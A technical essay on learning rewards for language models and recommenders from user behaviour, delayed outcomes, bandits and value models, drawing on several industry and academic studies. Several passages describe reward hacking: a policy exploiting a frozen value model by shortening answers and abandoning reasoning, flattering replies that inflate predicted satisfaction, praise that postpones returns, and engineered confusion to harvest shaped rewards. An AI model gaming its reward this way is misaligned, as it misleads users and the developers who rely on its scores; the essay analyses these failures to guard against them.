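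Version 12 had won only 43.7 per cent of comparisons on conversations from internal testers, which was a warning sign because the reward models gave conflicting results on whether it was an improvement. Nie and colleagues now treat a large conflict of this kind as a sign of overfitting and aim for win rates of about 60 per cent, with a ceiling of 65. They based the ceiling on a handful of releases and one clear failure, so it may not suit other developers. The reward that failed also appears to have been the one based on annotators' preferences, not a classifier of user behaviour. The team still gives the failure as one reason for keeping predicted user behaviour out of reinforcement learning.

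### Predicting the rest of a session

Recommender systems have a simpler version of the problem, because they choose among existing items instead of writing new text. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe how Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, predicts what people will do after they open an item. If the user's later actions in the session are $A_1, \dots, A_n$, the reward is

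$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, w(A_i)$$

where $w$ is the value of each action and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, gives less credit to actions further from the original item. As an invented example, let a save be worth 1 and everything else 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Someone opens a picture of a kitchen, and their second and fifth actions after that are saves. The picture earns $0.9 + 0.9^4$, or about 1.56. Pinterest's ranking model learns to predict this reward alongside immediate actions such as clicks, and the final ranking uses a weighted sum of the predictions.

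To decide which actions to reward, the researchers looked at people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 per cent of them were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. A model used to identify these people from one day's behaviour did only moderately well. Given one person who became more active and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly 65 to 70 per cent of the time.

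How the researchers measured behaviour affected which actions looked useful. People who clicked on more items than usual were more likely to become regular users, but people who clicked on a larger share than usual of the items they saw were less likely to. The raw number of clicks therefore mostly reflected how much people had browsed. Saves predicted more activity on both measures.

Pinterest's live tests used 1.5 per cent of traffic for three to four weeks. Rewarding downloads and screenshots later in the session raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36 per cent and the number of weekly users by 0.1 per cent. These effects are small, but they are more direct evidence than Meta's test of hearts, because Pinterest checked whether people came back.

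Pinterest also tried penalising items that people opened and abandoned within a second. Overall results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less frequent users were becoming less active. A half-second cut-off worked better for these users. With separate cut-offs, meaningful sessions rose by 0.16 per cent, and the number of active users rose in both groups.

Wang and colleagues also found that longer sessions were followed by earlier return visits, but they call this evidence "observational rather than causal". The live tests show that the new rewards changed behaviour, but they do not show that longer sessions caused people to return.

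### Purchases, complaints and polite thanks

Unlike a heart, a purchase costs the user money, and it may come soon after the advice. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used purchases to train a model on logs from a shopping assistant at JD.com, a Chinese retailer. They kept only conversations that ended in a purchase and had the model rank the products the search tool had found. If the purchased product was in position $k$ of the top ten, the reward was $1/\log_2(1+k)$, so first place earned 1, second 0.63 and tenth 0.29. A reply in the wrong format earned −1. They needed no classifier because the logs recorded which product the customer had bought.

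They then trained the model on customers' next messages. A copy of the model was given the message that followed a reply, such as a complaint about the delivery date, and used it to adjust the probability of each token. The model learned to match those probabilities without being given the message. After both stages, the average ranking score had risen from 0.44 to 0.65, and the share of cases in which the purchased product came first had risen from 27 to 42 per cent. Another language model judged that the new replies resolved the customer's complaint or request in 60 per cent of cases, compared with about 55 per cent before training.

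These tests used old logs, and Zhang and colleagues report no live experiment. A purchase is a poor substitute for the invented shop's thirty-day outcome, because a coat the customer returns earns the same reward as one they keep. Customers are probably more likely to buy what the old assistant showed them, so the reward may favour repeating its recommendations. Leaving out conversations without a purchase also removes every case where the best advice was to buy nothing.

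Customers' messages also have to be sorted before a model learns from them. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into parts and compare each part with the original request. If a customer asked for a black coat, "that one is blue" points out an error that any good answer would avoid, "a hood would be nice" adds an optional preference, and "do you sell socks?" gives the model nothing to learn about the coat. Corrections change the model's default behaviour, while a separate component learns when an optional preference is relevant. That component also needs examples of when to leave an answer unchanged. Without them, the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction fell from 69.7 to 57.6 per cent in one test.

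In logs from real users, about 38 per cent of the parts contained no usable signal. Feedback that was relevant, specific and clear about what to change appeared in 50 per cent of real users' tasks, compared with 97 per cent of simulated users' tasks. A method that works well with simulated users may therefore have much less to learn from with real users.

Politeness causes a more serious error. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, fine-tuned small models each simulated night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. One judge relied on the user's reaction and counted polite ways of giving up as success. Three of the five models trained on its selections collapsed. A more careful judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five models performed close to those trained on true outcomes. Their performance then declined, apparently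 because the judge accepted too few attempts. Across 97 runs, models tended to end up worse when failures made up a larger share of the accepted attempts (rank correlation −0.81).

Reading reactions correctly was not enough when the simulated customer couldn't see whether the assistant had completed the task. In that setting, 80 per cent of the accepted attempts were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. The invented shop has the same problem when someone sincerely thanks it for recommending a mattress they haven't slept on, because they don't yet know whether the advice was good.

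### Separating cause from correlation

The developer wants to know which replies cause a behaviour, but a classifier learns only which replies tend to come before it. Logs from language models help with this problem because the assistant's reply depends only on the text it has read and on random sampling. Among conversations with the same context, customers who received different replies therefore differ only by chance. Some customers are easier to please than others, but this can affect which reply they get only through what they have written.

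In practice, almost no context occurs twice, so the classifier has to compare replies from different conversations. Suppose 20 per cent of the shop's replies come just after the customer has said thanks. Customers give hearts to 4 per cent of those replies and 1 per cent of the others, whether or not the assistant says goodbye. The assistant says goodbye in 90 per cent of the replies that follow thanks and in 5 per cent of the rest. Overall, 3.5 per cent of replies with a goodbye get hearts, compared with 1.1 per cent of replies without one, so saying goodbye appears to about triple the rate of hearts even though it has no effect.

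A classifier that made full use of the context would attribute the difference to the customer's thanks, but one that relies on the word "bye" would reward it everywhere. Truncating long conversations makes this mistake more likely, because the assistant may have responded to something in the missing text.

Han and colleagues tested whether separate yes-or-no labels could replace direct comparisons between two replies to the same prompt. From each pair of replies in a public dataset, they kept one at random and labelled it as chosen or rejected. The resulting classifier was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the better reply, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples. This is encouraging for the loss function, but the random choice made good and bad replies equally common for every kind of prompt, whereas in real logs some kinds of conversation attract far more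 hearts than others whatever the model writes.

The shop can recreate some of that balance by randomly sending each customer one of two candidate replies. It can also check whether the classifier predicts the differences found in past live tests, which is a stricter test than predicting individual reactions. Neither check shows that more hearts lead to happier customers a month later.

### Retention as an objective

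Developers who distrust ratings such as hearts and thumbs often turn to retention, which is whether people come back. A company can observe retention for every user, and a cheerful sentence is less likely to bring someone back than to get a heart. People also tend to leave a service that keeps failing them. Many people browse Pinterest for ideas, so coming back is a reasonable sign that they found some.

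When an assistant solves a customer's problem, the customer may have no reason to return. Suppose 20 per cent of the shop's customers come back within two weeks after a good answer, because they want something else, and 35 per cent come back after a poor answer, mostly to ask the same question again. A perfect classifier of return visits would give the good answer 0.20 and the poor one 0.35, so training on these scores would favour the poor answer. Predicted continuation has the same fault on a shorter timescale, since a user who rephrases a question that the assistant misunderstood also counts as continuing.

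The results for Meta's characters cover engagement and reply quality, but not users' well-being. The earlier finding on loneliness after giving up AI is a reason not to assume that engagement and well-being go together. A model trained on retention might also learn to make people feel that they need it, which is a problem with how the model influences users rather than with how well their early behaviour predicts the outcome.

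Retention is also hard to predict from a single reply. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as retention, can be much harder to model than reactions. If half of users return anyway and one kind of reply raises that share by 0.1 percentage points, an experiment needs about 3.9 million users in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

The shop could improve the measure by recording why people return. A new purchase could count in the assistant's favour, while a second conversation about the same faulty coat could count against it. A customer who has just bought a mattress shouldn't count as lost if they stay away for years. Pinterest separates reasons to some extent by giving extra weight to engagement with items outside people's established interests. In its test, this raised the share of weekly users with at least two kinds of use by 0.18 per cent.

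### What the method needs

The method needs many examples of the behaviour, not just many conversations. Meta's classifier learned from 100,000 replies with hearts. At the same rate of 0.1 per cent, and with at most one heart per conversation, the invented shop would collect about 100 hearts a week and take 19 years to reach 100,000. Return requests might be a better choice. If 5 per cent of conversations led to one, the shop would have 100,000 examples after 20 weeks.

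Past responses also have to vary. If the old assistant never advised anyone against a purchase, its logs contain no examples of how customers react to such advice, and the classifier has to extrapolate from other replies. The shop could have the assistant try reasonable alternatives in a small share of conversations and record which replies it chose at random.

The classifier also needs retraining as the model and its users change. At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that a preference model trained on data up to a certain date correctly judged only 55 to 60 per cent of later comparisons of logged replies, and 72 to 74 per cent after it had trained on them. Training a chat model on prompts from recent conversations instead of older ones raised engagement depth by 10.6 per cent. Those results concern annotators' preferences and a model that changed often, but the same shifts affect a classifier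 of user behaviour.

The shop needs its thirty-day answers to detect when early behaviour has stopped reflecting the real outcome, because it can't detect this from new labels for the same behaviour. It should keep some of those answers out of training. If it checks the 200 answered conversations with the highest predicted scores each week, the margin of error on their success rate is about seven percentage points. That is enough to notice if only 50 per cent of those customers are glad when the classifier predicted 70, although a bias in who replies could still hide the problem.

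## Reward models trained while outcomes are still arriving

A customer may return a coat weeks after buying it, so some purchases that look successful now will still end in a return. The invented shop could leave recent purchases out of training until it knows which items customers kept, but then it would learn nothing about its newest assistant. It could instead label every item that hasn't come back as kept, but this would systematically overcount kept items. Advertisers have the same problem, because people may buy a product up to a month after seeing an advertisement.

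### How the naive label favours new versions

Suppose customers eventually return 20 per cent of purchases, and the delays before these returns follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 days. After $e$ days, the share of purchases that customers have returned is

$$p\,\big(1-\exp(-e/10)\big)$$

where $p = 0.2$ is the share they will ever return. After five days this comes to 7.9 per cent. Out of every 100 purchases, customers have returned 7.9, will return another 12.1 and will keep 80. An item that hasn't come back yet therefore still has a 12.1/92.1, or 13.2 per cent, chance of coming back.

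| Days since purchase | Returned so far | Chance that an item not yet returned will come back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 18.4% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| 30 | 19.0% | 1.2% |

Now the shop compares purchases made 30 days ago, under the old assistant, with purchases made five days ago, under a new one. If the two assistants are equally good, the return rate so far is 19.0 per cent for the old one and 7.9 per cent for the new one. If the new assistant is worse and customers will eventually return 30 per cent of what it recommends, its rate so far is still only 11.8 per cent. Its eventual rate would have to be 48 per cent for it to look as bad as the old one.

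A reward model trained on these labels would make the same mistake about individual replies. If the new assistant greeted customers by name and the old one didn't, the reward model would credit the greeting with preventing returns. Reinforcement learning would then favour whatever distinguishes the latest version, whether or not it helps customers. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, call this mismatch between early and true labels a feedback shift.

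The shop can compare two versions by judging both five days after purchase, provided returns take equally long under each. But if it trains a reward model on all its records, it has to account for their different ages.

### The delayed-feedback model

Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) does this with a two-part model, in which one part predicts whether the event will ever happen and the other predicts how long it will take. For the shop, let $p(x,y)$ be the probability that a customer who received reply $y$ in context $x$ will ever return the item, and let $\lambda(x,y)$ be the rate of the exponential delay, so the average delay is $1/\lambda$.

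If the customer returned the item after $d$ days, the likelihood is the probability of a return multiplied by the density of that delay:

$$p\,\lambda\exp(-\lambda d)$$

An item that is still with the customer after $e$ days could be there for two reasons. Either the customer will never return it, which has probability $1-p$, or they will return it but the delay is longer than $e$, which has probability $p\exp(-\lambda e)$. The likelihood is the sum:

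$$1-p+p\exp(-\lambda e)$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of these likelihoods over all purchases $i$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{returned}}\big[\log p_i+\log\lambda_i-\lambda_i d_i\big]\;-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{open}}\log\big[1-p_i+p_i\exp(-\lambda_i e_i)\big]$$

On the day of purchase, the likelihood of an open case is 1 whatever the value of $p$, so the model learns nothing from it. As the days pass, the likelihood approaches $1-p$, that of an ordinary "no". With the invented figures, an item still with the customer after five days lowers the predicted return rate about a third as strongly as one the customer has definitely kept.

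Another way to fit the model is to alternate between guessing the missing labels and re-estimating the rates. Each open case at five days counts as 13.2 per cent of a return. The 92.1 open cases then add 12.1 expected returns to the 7.9 that have already happened, giving the correct total of 20.

After training, the developer keeps the part that predicts whether the event will happen and discards the delay part, as *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains. The shop would use $1-p$ as the reward for a new reply.

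Real delays may not be exponential. For example, returns might cluster just before the return window closes. The model in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) learns the delay distribution from the data, and it predicted real advertising conversions better than the exponential version.

A harder problem is telling a low return rate from a long delay early on. If customers eventually returned 40 per cent of items with an average delay of 22.8 days, they would also have returned 7.9 per cent after five days. Only the timing of the returns within those five days could separate the two cases. Out of 10,000 purchases, customers would have returned 442 after two and a half days in one case and 415 in the other, a difference barely larger than chance variation. In practice, the shop would have to learn the delay mainly from older purchases and assume that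 it stays the same under the new assistant.

Other methods avoid some of these assumptions. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) divides the waiting period into windows and trains a separate prediction for each, labelling a purchase negative for a window only after that window has closed. The shop could predict returns in days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–30, which in the example are 7.9, 4.8 and 6.4 per cent of purchases. It could train the first prediction on last week's purchases, but the last would always need purchases at least a month old.

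*Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes advertising systems that enter every new case as a negative immediately and add a positive copy if the event happens later. If the shop did this, its data would eventually contain 100 negatives and 20 positives for every 100 purchases, so a classifier would learn a return rate of 20/120, or 16.7 per cent. Dividing that rate by one minus itself recovers the true 20 per cent. Yasui and Fujita instead weight training examples differently to correct for the labels that haven't arrived, and their method beat an existing one in offline and live tests.

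### When the reply changes the delay

The assistant can affect how long customers wait to return something as well as whether they return it. Suppose the new version praises each purchase so warmly that unhappy customers take 20 days on average to send an item back. Customers still eventually return 20 per cent of purchases, but after five days they have returned only 4.4 per cent. If the shop assumes the old average of 10 days, it will estimate an eventual return rate of 11.2 per cent. The assistant appears to have nearly halved returns when it has only postponed them, and a reward model trained this way would reward the postponement.

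Letting $\lambda$ depend on the reply helps only once enough returns have arrived to measure the new delay. Until then, the shop can hold back any version whose returns follow an unfamiliar pattern, or check it against purchases old enough that any returns would already have arrived.

Shopping data provide good evidence that delays depend on the case. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied clicks, purchases and refunds on Taobao, a Chinese shopping app, in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*. Groups of users who asked for more refunds also asked for them sooner, perhaps because they were disappointed immediately or because refunds were automatic. Users who bought more often after clicking also paid faster.

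When the outcome is a purchase without a refund, two delays bias the early label in opposite directions. A late purchase changes the label from "no" to "yes", and a late refund changes it back to "no". In one comparison, a model that predicted this outcome directly overestimated it by about 24 per cent. A model that predicted purchases and refunds separately overestimated it by only 4 per cent, although the two models ranked cases almost equally well.

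How much the shop learns from silence also depends on who stays silent. Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, measures the share of the information about the labels that is available before all of them have arrived. If all customers are alike, this share is

$$\eta = 1-(1-q)\,\frac{H_{\text{silent}}}{H_{\text{all}}}$$

where $q$ is the share of cases with a label so far. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when yes and no are equally likely, calculated for the silent cases and for all cases. After five days, customers have returned only 7.9 per cent of items, but $\eta$ is 28 per cent, because each day without a return is some evidence that the customer will keep the item.

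Early answers from a survey panel can be less informative than you would expect from their number. Suppose a shop surveys a panel of customers, 80 per cent of whom are happy. Everyone answers eventually, but in the first week only half of the happy customers do. The shop then has 40 per cent of the answers but less than 24 per cent of the information. All the answers so far are positive, while a third of the customers who haven't answered are unhappy. A model trained on the early answers alone would predict that every customer is happy.

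The delayed-feedback model suits returns because an item that never comes back counts as kept. It doesn't suit the shop's ordinary follow-up question, because 98 per cent of customers never answer it and a missing answer can't be counted as a "no", however long the shop waits.

### Updating a belief about the final reward

The only partial result discussed so far is that an event hasn't happened yet, but often more can be observed. For example, a listener who plays a new podcast on four of the first seven days is more likely to be a regular after two months than one who doesn't return that week. *Impatient Bandits*, whose journal version appeared in 2026, uses such partial results to choose among podcasts on Spotify. Its reward is the number of days on which a listener plays a show in the 60 days after discovering it.

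The method starts with a belief about each new show, based on complete 60-day records from earlier shows. The belief covers the expected listening on each day, the uncertainty in those estimates, and how listening on different days is correlated. Each day, a Bayesian filter updates the belief with the results that have arrived. If more listeners than expected return on day two, the filter also raises its estimates for later days, by an amount that depends on how strongly listening on those days was correlated with day two in earlier shows.

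The filter estimates differences between shows separately from differences between listeners, because hidden causes such as free time can link early and later listening regardless of the show. The method needs to estimate whether shows with high early averages also end up with high final averages.

The algorithm uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from the estimated probability distribution of each show's reward and recommends the show with the highest draw. As an invented example, suppose the distribution for show A has a mean of 5 days of listening and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the distribution for show B has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The algorithm would recommend B about 31 per cent of the time, because B might turn out to be better. As results come in and the uncertainty shrinks, it recommends the weaker show less often.

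### The Value of Progressive Feedback

The Value of Progressive Feedback measures how much partial results reveal about a show's true average reward, beyond what completed 60-day records already reveal. Formally, it is a conditional mutual information. In the Gaussian model that the researchers use, it equals

$$\mathrm{VoPF}=\frac12\log\frac{\text{variance given completed results only}}{\text{variance given completed and partial results}}$$

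where both variances describe the remaining uncertainty about the show's average reward. The calculation assumes that every past user had received that show, so the value depends on the shows and their listeners, not on which recommendations the algorithm made.

Regret is the difference in reward between the best show and the one recommended. The researchers prove an upper limit on the average regret on any day. Apart from a small rounding term, this limit equals the limit for an algorithm that ignores partial results, multiplied by $\exp(-\mathrm{VoPF})$. This factor is the ratio of the two standard deviations, so if partial results halve the uncertainty, they also halve the limit. If they reveal nothing, the factor is 1 and the limit stays the same. An algorithm that ignores partial results can't improve its choices before day 60, even after millions of recommendations.

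The factor also shows how closely an early measure must track the reward. With a single early measure and no completed records, it approaches $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ as the audience grows, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the early and final averages across shows. More listeners can't make up for a weak correlation, because a correlation of 0.5 lowers this limit by only 13 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for a correlation of 0.9.

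### The podcast experiments

The researchers first simulated recommendations by drawing from the real listening records of 200 shows. They compared the algorithm with one that waited 60 days for results, one that used only whether people returned on day two, and an ideal one that received every result immediately. The algorithm did only slightly worse than the ideal one. Waiting led to much higher regret over the first 60 days, and the day-two rule continued to make poor choices after that. In the 2023 version of *Impatient Bandits*, the day-two rule did about as well as the algorithm for roughly a month, then did worse.

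When a new show replaced the oldest one every day, the algorithm had less than half the regret of either of the two algorithms it was compared with. But when its starting belief was uninformative, rather than learned from how listening had developed for earlier shows, it did about as badly as waiting for the full outcomes. Most of the benefit therefore came from the data on earlier shows.

Spotify then ran a two-month live test with hundreds of millions of users. It ranked podcasts for both groups by the probability of a discovery multiplied by the expected listening afterwards, but used the filter to estimate that listening for only one group. For recently released shows, the filter led to nearly 30 per cent more discoveries per recommendation seen and over 50 per cent more days of listening. Across all shows, days of listening rose by 7 per cent, but there were slightly fewer discoveries.

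These effects are large for a live test, but the control system was easy to beat on new shows. None of them had 60 days of data, so the control gave them all the same default estimate. The test also ranked shows by expected reward, without deliberate exploration, so it supports the filter but doesn't show whether Thompson sampling helps.

### Feedback that arrives only as a total

The shop may learn only that 240 parcels came back today, not which conversations led to the returns. In *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) study this problem for an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options and sees only the sum of the rewards arriving in each round. They prove that if the algorithm knows the average delay, or a limit on it, the delay adds roughly a fixed amount to total regret, as it would if each reward were labelled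 with the choice that produced it.

The invented shop could compare the versions by using each for a long stretch. Say it sells 1,000 items a day, and customers return 20 per cent under version A and 30 per cent under version B. If the shop alternates the versions daily, returns stay close to 250 a day, and it learns almost nothing about which is better. If it uses A for a long time and then switches to B, daily returns rise from 200 to about 239 after five days and 295 after thirty. A change of season could produce a similar rise, so the shop would do better to print a version code on each return label. This would protect customers' privacy better than linking each parcel to a conversation, but a reward model still could not learn from the codes which replies were good.

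*Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (Luan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language models. A coding agent may take more than 200 turns and get one result at the end. At each turn, the method chooses among eight settings for activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it runs. It uses early hints to predict how well each setting will do, then corrects those predictions with the final result. Because that result can't be divided between settings, the method learns from tasks in which it happened to use the same setting throughout, and it randomizes its choices in a way that keeps such tasks common.

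The agent solved 65.0 per cent of 500 software repair tasks, compared with 62.0 per cent for the best fixed setting and 55.0 per cent without steering. On 89 terminal tasks, the figures were 34.8, 32.6 and 28.1 per cent respectively. The gains over the best fixed setting were 15 repairs and two terminal tasks, so they may be partly due to chance.

### What carries over to language models

No published work appears to have used the delayed-feedback likelihood to train a reward model for an assistant's replies. In principle, this would only require giving the reward model two outputs, $p$ and $\lambda$, and replacing the usual loss for yes-or-no labels with the loss above. The reward model would still be a classifier of user behaviour, with the weaknesses such classifiers have when a language model is trained against them.

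The closest work trains language models to predict how long patients will survive. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) gives an example in which patient A died after 5 years, B died after 10, and C left the study alive after 8. B and C both outlived A, but nobody knows which of them lived longer, so the model learns only from comparing A with B and A with C. *CACSurv* (2026) turns comparisons like these into a reward for reinforcement learning with GRPO.

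The shop could rank purchases the same way, putting an item returned on day 3 below one the customer still has on day 8. This would also put an item returned on day 20 above the one returned on day 3, which again rewards delay. Also, the medical models only predict outcomes, while an assistant's reply helps cause them.

*Impatient Bandits* applies most directly to choosing among finished versions of an assistant. The shop could give each version to some customers and revise its belief about their final satisfaction as returns and complaints arrive. It would need complete records from many earlier versions to form a good starting belief, but a new version every week gives it only 52 a year.

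The method is much harder to apply to individual replies than to podcasts. Thousands of people can hear the same podcast, so evidence about it builds up, but an assistant may never write the same reply twice. A reward model therefore has to generalise from other replies, and Thompson sampling would need reliable estimates of that model's uncertainty. The version of the method that takes account of each user is limited to linear and similar models. Training on a reward also changes what a language model writes, whereas podcasts don't change in response to the filter's estimates.

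*Nonstationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* shows that if conditions change about as fast as outcomes arrive, the outcomes are obsolete by the time they can be used. Early signals solve this problem only if their link to the final outcome stays the same, and each weekly update to the assistant may change that link.

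## Turning a final outcome into rewards for each step

When a thirty-day answer arrives, it gives the invented shop only one yes or no for the whole conversation. The customer may be happy with a coat because the assistant asked about the local weather in its second turn, despite a muddled reply about sizes in its fifth. Giving both turns the same credit would eventually work, because muddled replies would come before unhappy outcomes more often than clear ones would, but with 2,000 thirty-day answers a week that could take a long time.

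### Predicting the outcome partway through

A value model predicts the final outcome from an unfinished conversation. The state $s$ is everything said so far, and $V(s)$ is the predicted chance that the customer will be happy after thirty days. If $V$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 during the assistant's first turn, that turn probably helped.

The most direct way to train a value model is Monte Carlo learning, which uses finished conversations. The developer cuts each conversation off at several points and labels every piece with the final outcome, so all the pieces of a conversation with a happy customer get the label 1. Training then minimises the squared error or the cross-entropy loss. For any state, the best prediction is the share of conversations that ended well after reaching a similar state.

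Temporal-difference learning instead uses each prediction as the target for the one before it. After every step, it applies the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $r$ is any reward received on the way there, $\alpha$ is the size of the update, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, discounts later rewards. If $V(s)$ is 0.5, $V(s')$ is 0.6, there is no reward yet, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 1, the new value of $V(s)$ is 0.51. The last step has no next prediction, so its target is the outcome itself. Over many updates, information from real outcomes passes backwards to earlier states.

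The two methods can disagree when data are scarce. Suppose three cyclists ask for a coat, the assistant recommends coat A to all of them, and all three are unhappy. Another 300 customers bought coat A, and 60 per cent of them were happy. Monte Carlo learning predicts that a cyclist who asks for a coat has no chance of being happy. If the value model treats everyone who has just heard about coat A alike, temporal-difference learning predicts about 59 per cent. The temporal-difference estimate is better if the three cyclists were unlucky, but worse if coat A is bad for cycling.

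*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) shows that delay makes both methods worse. Monte Carlo estimates vary more because they average over everything that could happen later. Temporal-difference estimates start out biased, and the number of updates needed to correct them can grow exponentially with the number of steps before the reward. Each step is a decision, so the shop's thirty-day wait may add only one step.

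Temporal-difference learning also lets the shop learn from conversations that have no final answer yet. The shop could treat the seventh day after a purchase as another state, which includes any return request. The prediction made on day seven then becomes the target for the prediction made at the end of the conversation, and this target is available 23 days before the customer's answer. The day-seven prediction works much like a surrogate index, and it fails in the same way if a new version of the assistant changes how early behaviour relates to the final answer.

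### Adding rewards without changing the goal

A developer who has a value model can reward each turn for raising the prediction. Extra rewards can easily change what the model learns to do, but Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form that leaves the best policy unchanged:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $r$ is the original reward, $r'$ is the new one, and $\Phi$, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. A value model is a natural choice. Adding up the new rewards over an episode of $T$ steps gives

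$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r'_t \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t \;+\; \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) \;-\; \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The developer sets the potential of the final state, $\Phi(s_T)$, to zero. The total then differs from the original only by $\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the customer's opening message and on nothing the assistant does. Every policy's average total falls by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. A penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't alter this, since every possible response to the same opening message loses the same amount.

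Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing more about the task, a developer can't be sure that any other added reward will preserve the best policy, unless it only rescales the original reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the added rewards must sum to zero over any loop that returns the model to a state it has already visited. Suppose the shop rewarded each rise in the prediction but didn't penalize falls. The assistant could repeatedly confuse a customer, lowering the prediction from 0.6 to 0.4, then clear up the confusion and gain 0.2. Under potential-based shaping, it would lose 0.2 for causing the confusion, which would cancel the gain.

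In an invented three-turn conversation, the prediction starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. Thirty days later the customer reports being happy, so the outcome is 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the rewards are:

| Step | Prediction before | Prediction after | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | – | +0.1 |
| Turn 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | −0.2 |
| Turn 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | – | +0.3 |
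| Follow-up | 0.7 | 0 (end) | 1 | +0.3 |

The rewards sum to 0.5, which is the outcome minus the starting prediction. If the customer had been unhappy, the last reward would have been −0.7 and the sum −0.5.

The guarantee applies only if training credits each turn with all the rewards that follow it. Turn 2 lowered the prediction, but its own reward and the later ones add up to +0.4. Many training systems compromise by shrinking later rewards with a further factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, a method known as generalised advantage estimation:

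$$A_t = r'_t + \gamma\lambda\, r'_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2 r'_{t+2} + \cdots$$

| Turn | Advantage at $\lambda = 0$ | At $\lambda = 0.5$ | At $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +0.11 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +0.03 | +0.4 |
| 3 | +0.3 | +0.45 | +0.6 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the later predictions cancel, and each advantage is the outcome minus the prediction before that turn. A mistake in the value model then adds noise but doesn't favour one reply over another. But when a customer ends up happy, all three turns get positive credit. At $\lambda = 0$, the assistant can learn from a single conversation that turn 2 went badly, but only if the value model is right. If a flattering reply wrongly raises the prediction, the reply is still rewarded, because the correction comes at the follow-up, where the assistant made no choice.

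### When the prediction replaces the outcome

The first three rewards in the example are available as soon as the conversation ends, but the last one takes thirty days. Updating the assistant immediately, without the last reward, would teach it to raise the prediction regardless of what happened to the customer, because the first three rewards add up to 0.2, which is the final prediction minus the starting one.

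Suppose every conversation starts with a predicted 0.5 chance that the customer will be happy. A frank assistant raises the prediction to 0.6, and 60 per cent of its customers are happy. A flattering one raises it to 0.8, but only 50 per cent of its customers are happy. The frank assistant earns 0.1 on average with or without the final correction, while the flattering one earns 0.3 without it and an average of zero with it.

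In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately replaced the outcome in this way for mathematics problems, using a method called Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO). They first trained a language model with 4 billion parameters alongside a value model, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that relies on a value model to compute advantages. This stage used about 560,000 attempts whose answers a program had checked. They then froze the value model and continued training the language model with the value model's predictions as the only reward. Unlike the program, the value model can judge an attempt that stops before giving an answer.

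The language model soon exploited the value model's raw prediction, which was lower for longer attempts even when the problem and result were the same. Within 100 training steps, the language model's responses were 73 per cent shorter and it had largely stopped reasoning. When Li and colleagues corrected the score for length but still used it as a continuous reward, accuracy on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose to 29.2 per cent, compared with a best of 25.0 per cent from training on checked answers. But in every run with a continuous reward, the gain later shrank and response length drifted.

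Their solution was a yes-or-no reward:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v - b(\ell) > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $v$ is the value model's prediction at the last token, $b(\ell)$ is a correction for the response's length $\ell$, and $\tau$ is a threshold. They fitted the correction and the threshold on 512 checked attempts, where the rule agreed with the program 93.4 per cent of the time. Once an attempt passes the threshold, raising its score further earns nothing. Three runs of 310 to 378 steps remained stable with this reward.

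After 300 steps, average accuracy on four sets of test questions rose from 40.0 per cent to 41.1 per cent with RFPO and 41.8 per cent with PPO on checked answers, so there was little improvement for RFPO to match. RFPO's savings in computing time were clearer. When the researchers limited attempts to 4,096 tokens, about half didn't finish. Under that limit, RFPO averaged 47.6 per cent on two mathematics tests during training and used 264 GPU-hours, while PPO averaged 46.6 per cent and used 327. With a limit of 5,120 tokens, PPO reached 48.3 per cent but used 388 GPU-hours.

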